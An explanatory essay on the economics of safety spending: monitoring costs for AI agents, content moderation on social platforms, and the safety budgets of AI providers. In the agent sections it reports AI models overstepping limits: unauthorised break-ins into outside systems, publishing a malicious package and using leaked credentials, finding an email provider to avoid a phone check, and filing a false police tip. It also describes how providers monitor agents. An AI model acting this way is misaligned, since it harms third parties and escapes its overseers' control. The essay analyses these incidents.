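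OpenAI has not said how many chats it has ended or how many accounts it has paused or banned, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). It also hasn't defined the warning signs that make ChatGPT more cautious.

OpenAI may notify parents who link their account to their teenager's when its software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. If the software caught 80% of such cases and reviewers recognised 80% of those, parents would hear about only 64%. Reviewers can't correct the software's misses because they never see the conversations it fails to flag. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report in October that found the alerts had not worked.

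## What changes when AI systems act for their users

The violent or suicidal plans that OpenAI's reviewers look for usually cause harm only when a person carries them out, which can leave time to intervene. An AI agent, which takes actions as well as answering questions, can delete files, break into a server or buy the wrong thing within seconds of a bad decision. Its provider has to monitor the model's actions as well as users' requests, and has less time to react.

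### How agents change the cost formula

The variable part of the cost formula is N·a·(s + f·h). Agents can raise every term except N, the number of users.

Activity (a) probably changes the most. Someone who chats with a model for an hour a day can send only as much as they can type in that time, while ten agents running around the clock do 240 hours of work a day, all of which the provider has to check. The need for human supervision still limits how much agents can do. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in a recent six-month period needed at least one human intervention, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. This limit will loosen as models need less help.

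Steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to a break-in, so a check has to cover the whole sequence, which makes screening (s) more expensive and human review (h) slower. Anthropic disclosed seven test runs in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

The flag rate (f) can rise because rule-breaking has more sources. On a social network, users break the rules. An agent can break them because its user told it to, because a web page or email contained planted instructions (prompt injection), or because the model made a bad decision on its own. A provider that screened only users' requests would miss the last two.

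Each tool also adds product surface, which raises the fixed cost (F). These are examples of the work that four common tools create:

| Tool | Rule to write | Test to run | Incident to prepare for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Which forms an agent may submit | Pages with planted instructions | A false report to an authority |
| Code | Which systems it may connect to | Attempts to leave its closed environment | A break-in at another company |
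| Email | Whom it may write to | Messages that ask for private files | A leak of personal data |
| Payments | How much it may spend without asking | Fake shops and ambiguous orders | A disputed purchase |

It is hard to write complete rules for a tool. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal details and destructive submissions, but left the model free to submit other forms. On 18 July 2026 the model filled in a police form about an unsolved murder and claimed to recall someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

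AI systems can also combine tools in harmful ways that tests of one tool at a time would probably miss. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 used a disposable email address to open an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Four tools make six pairs and eight make 28, so testing costs can rise faster than the number of tools, although some pairs matter much more than others.

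### What OpenAI discloses about monitoring

The clearest public sign of what agents cost to supervise came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had added monitoring for misaligned behaviour (harmful or unauthorised actions by the model itself) to all tool-using inference in Astra's external deployment, "with significant compute cost". It did not give a percentage for this cost.

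OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of its internal monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference being monitored, with large differences between workloads. That is about twenty times the overhead Anthropic reported for screening text for weapons requests, and close to the peak OpenAI reached when it used safety reasoning heavily in some launches. OpenAI's external system for monitoring customers' agents is similar to the internal one, but the 20% may not carry over, because it comes from training and evaluation. A customer's agent that only looks up a web page might take less compute to check.

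OpenAI's monitored volume grew because the company changed its policy, which increased the bill faster than any rise in the number of users could have. OpenAI had long monitored its internal coding agents and long-running sessions, but it concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest. In August it began to require monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, Astra's predecessor. After early tests on 7 August suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. Less than four weeks later, it included customers' use too.

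A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the 20% compute cost of its safety monitoring on to customers because it reflected internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI didn't say what share of its total computing it monitored. The statement came before the external monitoring started, so it doesn't establish who pays for that.

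Neither of OpenAI's two announcements gives the number of tasks monitored, the number of alerts or the share of alerts that were false. The closest figure comes from a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. That ratio isn't enough to estimate how many reviewers the flags would require. If Sol drew 20 flags and Astra ten, Astra's rate would be about 185 flags per million tasks, which would take about 31 hours to review at ten minutes each. If Sol drew 2,000 and Astra 1,000, Astra's rate would be about 18,500 per million tasks, which would take about 3,100 hours.

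Responding to alerts quickly adds a fixed cost. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging a concern. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, which should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A company would need at least 15 people to fill one seat on each of the three teams day and night. If alerts stay rare, it could avoid part of that cost by calling in people who have other work.

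### When one user in twenty switches to agents

An invented example shows how much the mix of users matters. Suppose a chat user costs a provider $2 a month in inference, and screening adds 1%, or 2 cents. An agent user costs $200 a month, and monitoring adds 10%, or $20. If everyone only chats, safety computing averages $0.02 per user. If 5% of users switch to agents, the average is

0.95 × $0.02 + 0.05 × $20 ≈ $1.02

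The safety cost is 51 times as high with the same number of users. The average inference cost per user rises about sixfold, from $2 to $11.90, and safety's share of that cost rises from 1% to 8.6%. Multiplying these two increases gives the 51-fold rise.

If the number of users also doubled during the switch, total safety computing would rise 102-fold, an elasticity of about 6.7 with respect to users. That elasticity is useless as a forecast because safety computing would grow in proportion to users again once the mix of chat and agent users stopped changing. The table shows how much the result depends on the share of users who run agents and the overhead of monitoring them, both of which providers rarely publish.

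| Users who run agents | 1% monitoring | 10% monitoring | 20% monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.04 | $0.22 | $0.42 |
| 5% | $0.12 | $1.02 | $2.02 |
| 20% | $0.42 | $4.02 | $8.02 |

At $1.02 a month, the provider would spend about $12 per user a year. It could well afford this if agent users paid by the token, since revenue would then rise with the computing they used. On a flat subscription, the heaviest users would cost the most to serve and monitor while paying no more than anyone else.

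### What an incident costs

Incidents add costs that don't appear in a monitoring budget, and Anthropic's disclosures between July and October 2026 show what they consist of.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three break-ins, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) from cybersecurity tests. The scan missed some transcripts of tests in which the model had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for an outside review, and found a fourth break-in dating from January.

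Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity, a rate of one harmful run for every 1.3 million transcripts Claude reviewed. People reading the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each would have needed about 1.5 million hours, costing £31 million to £60 million at Ofcom's wage rates. Claude's review would have cost $4.6 million if each transcript contained 100,000 tokens and Claude cost a hypothetical $5 per million tokens.

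Reviewing a random 5% of transcripts costs a twentieth as much as reviewing all of them, but it has a 95% chance of missing an incident that appears in only one transcript. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

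Anthropic found the false murder tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the Philadelphia police nine days later. The police had been unaware of the tip, which the website had marked as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable", but quicker notification could have saved at most nine of the 81 days. Faster detection would have required checking more logs sooner.

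Investigation takes skilled labour. Anthropic's researchers studied why the models attacked real systems by reading the models' reasoning, rerunning them from chosen points with altered evidence and examining their internal activity. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate independently for eight weeks, with an option to extend. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, five full-time investigators would cost $160,000 for the eight weeks.

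*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) covers a separate case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test. The paper, published on 23 October, more than eleven weeks after the institute's own report, reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is about one run in five, compared with seven runs in hundreds of millions of transcripts in Anthropic's search. The number of incidents therefore depends far more on what agents are doing, and with which safeguards, than on how many are running.

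The cost of notifying outside organisations depends on how many of them an agent has interacted with. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. The company notified each agency and briefed the White House, although it judged the real-world impact minimal. The organisations also bear costs, as the Philadelphia police did when they searched their tip records.

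Lost work probably costs more than all of this. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning. In October it turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after its own models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When it later moved Astra into more secure environments, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, while other models' allocation rose by 17.2%. Many of the chips were therefore used for other work, and the main loss was delay to OpenAI's most advanced research.

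Preventing incidents also diverts staff. In April, before any of these disclosures, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that reassigned about 150 product engineers and paused most new features. If each engineer cost $400,000 a year and the effort lasted three months, their time alone would have cost $15 million, or $15 per user for a service with a million users and 1.5 cents per user for one with a billion.

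These costs are weak evidence about customers' agents, because the break-ins happened in tests that ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released models, and the company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But customers run many tasks. If one in ten million went badly wrong, a provider whose agents performed 100 million tasks a day would face ten incidents daily.

### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

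Payments will probably cause more routine incidents than anything else agents do. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a refundable hotel room, and it books a non-refundable one. The user tells the bank that they never agreed to the purchase. The hotel loses the money if the bank reverses the payment, and the user loses it if the bank refuses. The AI provider, whose model made the mistake, loses nothing unless it has promised compensation or a court orders it to pay.

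The law on unauthorised payments doesn't fit payments made by AI agents well. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but the limit doesn't protect someone who gave another person authority to use the card. A user who gives an AI agent their card has arguably given it that authority, even if the agent then doesn't follow their instructions. Whether the user gave permission also depends on a conversation that the AI provider has on record but the shop and the bank can't see.

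Suppose a disputed order costs the fraud section's invented shop $40 in goods and $82 in handling, for a total of $122. The $82 is the average that merchants reported for customers who dispute their own purchases. If agents make a million $50 purchases a month and buyers dispute 0.5% of them, the losses come to $610,000 a month, or 61 cents per purchase. A provider that earned a 2% commission, or $1 per purchase, would spend 61% of that commission covering all the losses.

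Asking the user to confirm each purchase would prevent many disputes. If the extra step put off one buyer in a hundred, and each lost sale would have made the shop $10 in profit, the step would cost the shop an average of 10 cents per purchase. It would pay for itself wherever it prevented disputes on more than about 0.08% of purchases, well below the 0.5% in the example. But the shop loses the $122 from each dispute and the provider decides whether to ask, so the provider has little reason to add the step unless it shares the loss. Confirmation also makes the agent wait for a person, which removes part of the reason for using an agent.

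Better models would cause fewer disputes. OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned actions, including unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and workplace tests. Its overview doesn't give a rate for these actions, so a shop or a bank couldn't use the result to price the risk.

### Identity checks for risky uses

A provider can also check a user's identity before letting their agent do something risky. The cost of this check doesn't rise with the number of tokens used, as the cost of monitoring does. Suppose each check costs $2. A service with 100 million users would pay $200 million to check everyone, or $2 million to check only the 1% who want the riskiest tools. If knowing an agent user's identity let the provider cut monitoring costs from 10% to 8% of $200 a month, it would save $4 a month and recover the cost of the check in about two weeks.

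The provider may also lose honest users who dislike showing identity documents. If one in ten of the users it asked left for this reason, and each would have brought $20 a month in profit, the provider would lose an average of $2 a month for every user it asked, half of what it saved on monitoring.

Such checks are of limited use when another service has weaker ones, as the Mythos 5 incident shows. The model needed a phone number to register an email address. To buy one, it tried to use credentials for payment services and to find cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found an email provider that didn't require a number. A person could likewise avoid an AI provider's checks by moving to a provider that asked for less.

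Providers can reserve the strictest treatment for a few customers. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, which doesn't affect other users. Anthropic asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices including isolated environments and continuous monitoring. Vetting an organisation costs far more than checking a passport, but there are few to vet, and the customer pays for much of the monitoring.

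### Agents as investigators

Agents could also reduce the cost of supervising agents. Anthropic's search of 9.2 million transcripts would hardly have been possible with human readers. OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models, so that its safeguards can grow with the models' abilities. Agents might also handle support work, such as gathering the records for a disputed purchase. If they cut the cost of handling each dispute from $82 to $20, the 5,000 monthly disputes in the payments example would cost $310,000 less per month.

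People remain a bottleneck where they have to make the final decision. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged the suspicious ones, but a person had to decide on each one, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms. Letting software decide would remove this bottleneck, but it would risk failures like the one that let hackers take over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant.

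Cheaper investigation may not reduce the total by much either. Suppose each agent user in the invented service runs 500 tasks a month, and one task in 10,000 needs an hour-long investigation at $50 an hour. Investigations then cost $2.50 per agent user a month, on top of $20 for monitoring. If an AI investigator handled every case for $1 and passed one in ten to a person, investigations would cost 30 cents instead, cutting the total by about a tenth. Cutting the monitoring overhead from 10% to 5% would save more than four times as much.

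## How platforms decide what to spend on safety, and what competition does to it

Twitter could have spent anywhere from 1% to 17% of its revenue on moderating hate speech, depending on the target it set. In *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) works out that a company seeking the largest possible profit should increase this spending until the last dollar brings in only a dollar of extra advertising revenue.

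### The basic model

In this model, a platform sells its users' attention to advertisers and makes two choices. It decides how many ads to show per minute of use, which works like a price because users pay with their time. It also decides what share of hateful posts to remove. Ordinary users like a stricter service better and will sit through more ads, while users who post hate dislike being censored and will sit through fewer. More moderation pays as long as

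ad revenue gained from ordinary users − ad revenue lost from users who post hate > cost of the extra moderation

Suppose removing another 1% of hateful posts would bring in $3 million a year from ordinary users, lose $0.5 million from hateful ones and cost $2 million. The platform would gain $0.5 million. Removing the next 1% might bring in a net $2 million and cost $2.5 million, so the platform would stop. If that second step also prevented $1 million of harm to people outside the platform, such as victims of hate crimes, it would be worth $3 million to society. The platform still wouldn't take it, because nobody pays it to prevent that harm.

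Platforms seem to contribute to harm offline. In *Moderating Without Censuring*, a study of Germany's law against hate speech, Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán found that effective moderation can reduce hate offline as well as online.

A profit-seeking platform can also remove too much content, because it sets its rules to please users who are deciding whether to stay a little longer, and its most committed users may want different rules.

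Under this rule, review spending grows in proportion to users. When a platform doubles in size, removing another 1% of hateful posts takes about twice as many reviewers and brings in about twice as much advertising, so the most profitable share to remove stays the same.

Platforms can also control how much hate people see by adjusting how many ads each user gets, which changes how long hateful users stay, Jiménez-Durán writes in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Jiménez-Durán therefore doubts that advertisers' worries are the main reason platforms moderate, and expects most of the benefit to come from users who spend more time on the service.

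### Two experiments on Twitter

In the summer of 2020, Jiménez-Durán tested this with 6,148 tweets, 98% of which contained a slur about disability and the rest a term used to deny the Holocaust. Jiménez-Durán reported a random half of the tweets to Twitter for hateful conduct and tracked the people involved for three weeks.

Twitter removed 3.5% of the tweets in the reported group and 2.1% of the others. People whose tweets were reported didn't spend significantly less time on Twitter afterwards, and they posted about as much hate as before. But the people they had attacked spent 13 more minutes a week on the site, a 13.4% increase, judging by how much they tweeted and liked.

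That is the pattern the model requires, but the size of the gain is hard to believe. Reporting led to only 1.4 extra removals per 100 tweets, so if removals caused the whole effect, each one would have had to add about 46 hours of use in three weeks. Twitter also seems to have locked some accounts temporarily, and it told Jiménez-Durán that 8.8% of the reported accounts had broken its rules. Even if reporting led to sanctions in all those cases, each sanction would have had to add more than seven hours to a base of about five, so the true gain is probably smaller.

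The effect is also worth little money. If Twitter earned a hypothetical 10 cents in advertising per hour of use, the extra 39 minutes over three weeks would be worth 6.5 cents. Reviewing an English tweet costs about 20 cents, so the review would pay for itself only if the effect lasted at full strength for about nine weeks.

In the second experiment, Jiménez-Durán asked 3,000 American Twitter users how much money they would want to give up social media for a week. Some had just learned that Twitter acted on 3.6% of hateful tweets, and the others that it acted on 9.1%. (Both figures were true, under looser and stricter definitions of hate.) The first group wanted an average of $33.7 and the second $33.6, so users didn't value social media more when they expected more moderation. They also tended to overestimate how much moderation there was. Before they learned the figure, their median guess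 was 36%.

Other evidence suggests that moderation can lose a platform money even before it pays its reviewers. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, found that platforms face a trade-off between curbing toxicity and increasing engagement. They used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. In the paper's 2025 version, those users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer ads, and a survey experiment suggested that toxic posts arouse curiosity. Both field results can be true, because an insult may drive away its target while entertaining onlookers. A platform that wanted only engagement would then protect the targets but leave much of the toxic exchange visible to others.

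### Advertising or subscriptions

The best policy also depends on how a platform earns its money. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, by Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, models a single platform whose potential users range from 0 (the mildest) to 1 (the most extreme). Extreme users get the most out of posting, and everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. The platform picks a point on the scale and tries to remove all posts more extreme than that. Moderation costs nothing in this model, so the platform cares only about revenue.

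Liu and colleagues conclude that a platform funded by advertising is more likely to moderate than one funded by subscriptions, but removes less content when it does. With the paper's example values, 47% of potential users would join an unmoderated platform that sold ads. Removing everything above 0.71 on the paper's scale of extremeness would raise that to 71%, its maximum. A subscription platform would remove everything above 0.41, because mild users must like the service enough to pay for it. Its paying users would rise from 22% to 41% of potential users.

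Better technology doesn't always lead to stricter moderation. Once detection software is fairly accurate, further improvement lets both ad-funded and subscription platforms relax their standards, since they can keep mild users happy while trying to remove less. An ad-funded platform might even turn down a free, perfect filter, because an imperfect one lets some extreme users stay, which gives it more viewers to sell to advertisers. This happens only when users don't much mind having their posts removed. A subscription platform always wants the better filter, because it can raise its fee as the service improves.

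These results assume that users know the platform's policy, and the Twitter survey suggests that most don't. Liu and colleagues also compared the written rules of 103 platforms. Only two did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Platforms that sold ads tended to have looser rules. This pattern agrees with the model, although a strict rule may have little effect without staff to enforce it.

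### Advertisers' tastes and rival platforms

Liu and colleagues assume that advertisers care mainly about the size of the audience. Madio and Quinn (2024), in *Content Moderation and Advertising in Social Media Platforms*, assume instead that advertising on a platform with unsafe content hurts an advertiser's reputation. In their model, moderation makes the platform safer for brands, but it also attracts or repels users, depending on whether they dislike or enjoy the unsafe content. The platform removes none of that content if users enjoy it enough and advertisers mind it only a little.

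A platform doesn't always moderate more when its advertisers are more sensitive to unsafe content. The table uses the values used to produce one of Madio and Quinn's charts, except that users are indifferent to unsafe content.

| Advertisers' loss from unsafe content | Share of unsafe content the platform removes |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9% |
| 0.4 | 13% |
| 0.6 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 1% |

When moderation is expensive, as it is here, a platform can't make itself safe enough for very sensitive advertisers. Few of them buy ads, so moderation protects little revenue. If moderation were cheap, the platform would keep removing a larger share of content as advertisers became more sensitive.

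Madio and Quinn then add competition. They assume two identical platforms, users who join only one of them and advertisers who use both. When users can switch more easily, both platforms moderate less, unless

users' dislike of unsafe content > ½ × advertisers' loss from it × users' annoyance at each ad

Competition can weaken a platform's incentive to remove unsafe content, for a reason other than the cost of reviewers. A cleaner platform attracts more advertisers and so shows more ads, and users annoyed by the ads can leave for a rival. Whether competition helps or hurts safety therefore depends on how much users dislike unsafe content, which the field experiments leave uncertain.

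### Why rivalry might help or hurt

Competition also changes what a company loses by cutting its safety budget. A cut pays if

saving per user > share of users who leave × profit per user

Meta spent $1.25 per user on safety in 2023, so halving the budget would have saved about 62 cents per user. At a hypothetical profit of $10 per user, the cut would have raised profit unless more than about 6% of users left. Competition makes it easier for users to leave, but it also lowers the profit on each user, so a platform loses less when one leaves. The table uses invented numbers.

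| Market | Users who leave | Profit per user | Loss per original user | Does a 62-cent cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant platform | 2% | $10 | 20 cents | Yes |
| Rivals, and users notice the cut | 15% | $6 | 90 cents | No |
| Rivals, and users don't notice | 1% | $6 | 6 cents | Yes |

People who think competition squeezes safety spending argue that users rarely notice safety work. Users see the scam that got through but not the thousands that the platform stopped, and most Twitter users in the survey greatly overestimated how much the company moderated. A company that pays for this work has less to spend on features that users can see, so its managers may have to follow a rival's cuts even if they would prefer that nobody cut. Investors can also push for cuts. Practitioners interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* described a "growth at all costs" model, and one said that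 growth and engagement metrics work against moderation. These practitioners have an interest in bigger safety budgets, but they also see how companies set them.

People who think competition protects safety reply that some failures are easy to notice. Someone who loses money to a scammer or faces daily abuse knows that the service failed, and advertisers can check what appears beside their ads and move their budgets. A dominant platform loses less by neglecting either group because they have few alternatives. *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025) warns that competition can also end in monopoly, because platforms can use the amount of advertising they show to tip the market, after which the winner can exploit its users.

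Users who switch platforms don't always want stricter rules. According to ProMarket's article, sign-ups soared at Gab, a platform popular with the far right, when larger platforms suspended Donald Trump, while Musk's purchase of Twitter sent other users to Mastodon, which had a reputation for being safer.

### What advertisers did after X's cuts

X provides the most visible test. Within days of Musk's purchase in October 2022, the company dropped its policy on COVID-19 misinformation and began to demote hateful posts instead of removing them, according to *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026). The company also reinstated most of the accounts it had suspended. Suspensions for hate speech fell from 104,565 in the first half of 2022 to 2,326 in the second half of 2024.

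Stray is less sure that users saw more hate. One study found about 50% more hateful posts between the purchase and June 2023 than before, and 70% more likes on them. But Sprinklr, an analytics firm, found that in early 2023 toxic posts received only a third as many views as other posts. X has not published the data needed to tell whether users saw more hate.

Madio and Quinn report that GroupM, the world's largest buyer of advertising, classified Twitter as a high-risk platform immediately after the purchase. Twitter's ad revenue fell from $4 billion in 2021 to $2.3 billion in 2023 and $1.7 billion in 2024, then rose to $1.8 billion in 2025, according to Alex Weprin of The Hollywood Reporter. In the second quarter of 2026 it was $367 million, about a third of what Twitter earned in its last quarter as a public company, according to MediaPost's *Expletive Not Deleted* (2026).

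The cuts to moderation probably cost X more than they saved. Ad revenue was $1.7 billion lower in 2023 than in 2021. Paying 2,300 moderators $20 an hour would cost about $90 million a year. Even if X had saved all of that, the cuts would have lost money if they caused more than about 5% of the fall in ad revenue. They may not have caused the whole fall, since Musk also insulted advertisers in public and X later sued some of them.

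X's cuts are weak evidence that competition forces companies to spend less, because Musk had promised looser rules for the sake of free speech. Advertisers' response is better evidence that competition can hurt platforms that neglect safety, since advertisers could spend their money elsewhere. But X didn't restore its old rules. Musk's views may explain that, and so may Madio and Quinn's model, in which a platform gains little from moderating once it can't attract the most sensitive advertisers.

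X also sued the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, through which advertisers had bargained together with platforms over common safety standards. Two days after X filed the suit in August 2024, the alliance said it would close because it couldn't afford to fight the case, according to Webster (2024). A US judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because X hadn't shown that an antitrust violation had harmed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). In July the World Federation of Advertisers, which had founded the alliance, nevertheless settled with X and agreed not to restart the alliance or form a similar one, according to MediaPost's *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit*.

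Each advertiser can still leave a platform, but it now has to judge safety without that shared standard. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) found that the services that sell such judgements disagree even about ordinary news articles. Agreements like the advertisers' could stop a race to the bottom, but they also expose their members to antitrust suits, which are expensive even for the side that wins.

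### Meta's looser rules and its income from scam ads

Meta loosened its moderation rules in January 2025. It narrowed what its software looked for and replaced its American fact-checkers with notes written by users, an approach it said had worked on X. Copying a rival's cheaper method fits the idea that competition reduces spending on safety. But Meta also blamed mistaken removals for the change, and it made the announcement two weeks before Donald Trump, a long-standing critic of its moderation, returned to office. The timing doesn't show whether competition, mistaken removals or politics drove the decision.

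Advertisers as a group stayed with Meta after it loosened its rules. Its revenue was about $90 billion in the first half of 2025, against an average of roughly $80 billion per half-year in 2024. The comparison with X is imperfect, because Meta's changes were milder and its chief executive hadn't insulted advertisers. Still, many businesses would struggle to reach their buyers without Meta, and the episode supports the view that a dominant company loses less revenue when it loosens its rules.

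Internal documents show more directly how Meta weighed safety against revenue. Reuters described them in November and December 2025, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the prize-winning articles. Late in 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Meta didn't deny making the estimate but called it "rough and overly-inclusive". It said the figure counted many legitimate ads and the true number was lower, but declined to give a new one.

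Reuters reported that Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam ads with the highest legal risk earned it $3.5 billion every six months. According to one document, the company's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, although Meta says this isn't its policy. Comparing fines with revenue leaves out the victims' losses, as the basic model does.

Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. By the same reasoning as for suspicious trial sign-ups, that threshold makes sense if a wrongful ban costs the company 19 times as much as a scammer it lets through. Meta charged higher ad prices to suspected scammers below the threshold. The company says the higher prices were meant to make them less competitive in its ad auctions, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

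In the first half of 2025, according to Reuters, Meta's team for vetting questionable advertisers couldn't take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

Meta's other plans give that reply some support. The company aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a fall of 2.8 percentage points, more than 18 times the reported cap. The target and the cap could still be compatible, because when Meta blocks a scam ad, the next bidder buys the space and Meta loses only the difference in price. But the manager in charge seems to have treated the cap as a real limit, telling staff to be cautious and writing, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

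Meta's experience in China suggests that it could have done more to stop banned ads. In 2024 the company calculated that these ads brought in about 19% of its $18 billion in Chinese revenue. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of that year. Meta then disbanded the team after Mark Zuckerberg weighed in, Reuters reported, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Meta said the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. It also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% globally over 18 months.

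The documents suggest that competition did little to prevent these decisions. An internal review in April 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. If that had driven enough users and honest advertisers to Google, stopping the scams would have paid for itself. The documents don't show that competition caused the decisions, though, because a monopoly that weighed revenue against fines could have made all the same ones.

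Customers had influence where they could threaten revenue. In 2022 Meta told staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, partly because those scams might upset advertisers. Ordinary users had less influence. By 2023 they were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers who had messaged them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them, by its own staff's estimate.

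### Rivalry over AI and the layoffs of 2026

A company can also neglect safety in one business because it faces strong competition in another. Around 2023, Meta was putting so much into virtual reality and AI that it ordered safety staff to limit their use of its computers and "keep the lights on", Reuters reported. Layoffs had removed everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. Meta says it has since substantially expanded the staff who work on scam ads. But while competing in AI, it planned up to $72 billion of capital spending for 2025, more than 14 times its 2023 safety budget.

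This kind of rivalry may have contributed to the layoffs of 2026, but cheaper software alone would explain most of them, since a monopoly would also have replaced reviewers with models that cost a small fraction as much. Rivalry would be the better explanation if companies had lowered their standards in step, but the staffing figures don't show that. Meta employees described shrinking teams, while TikTok's count of EU moderators rose slightly in the first half of the year.

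## Whether competition squeezes safety spending at AI providers

Outsiders could use moderator counts to check whether Meta and TikTok were cutting review at the same time. They can't do this for AI providers, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to publish a yearly budget or headcount for trust and safety on their AI services, and the figures they do release measure different things.

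| Provider | Nearest public figures | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitoring costs about 20% of the internal agent computing it covers; about 200 police referrals in a quarter | Share of all computing monitored, safety staff, spending |
| Anthropic | Safety work took about 6% of research computing in one week; screening added about 1% to the cost of running one large model | Safety staff, spending |
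| Google | Cost of its cyberattack checks relative to a full model | Safety staff, spending |
| Meta | $5 billion and 40,000 people in 2023, for all safety work | Anything specific to its AI services |
| xAI | 1,275 moderators at X, the social network under the same owner | Staff or spending for its AI models |

### What 6% of research computing could mean

Anthropic has disclosed the most about how it divides its computing. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and where its computing goes. Anthropic estimated that from 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its research computing and AI-led research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

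*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. The share that went to research isn't public. If it was between 30% and 70%, safety research's 6% of that share came to $180 million to $420 million in the quarter, or about 1% to 2.5% of Anthropic's $16.8 billion revenue. Meta's whole safety budget in 2023 was 3.7% of revenue, but most of that paid for policing users, whereas the 6% probably excludes the screening of customers' conversations.

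Anthropic warned against reading too much into the share of computing that goes to safety research, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Safety research usually needs far less computing than training a leading model, so it can use a small share of computing and a large share of staff time.

According to the same disclosure, software flags about 100,000 transcripts of Anthropic's internal agents a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. At an hour each, those reviews would take one person little more than a working week. Having people spend ten minutes on each of the 100,000 would take about 420 full-time staff. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, they would cost $87 million a year, or 0.13% of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic could easily afford that. It may have judged that most flags don't deserve a person's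 time, or it may not have enough people who can follow what an agent did over several hours.

Even a company that wanted to publish its safety budget would find it hard to separate safety spending from other spending. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because it has commercial as well as public value. If a project makes Claude both more reliable and easier to sell, someone would have to decide how much of its cost counts as safety spending.

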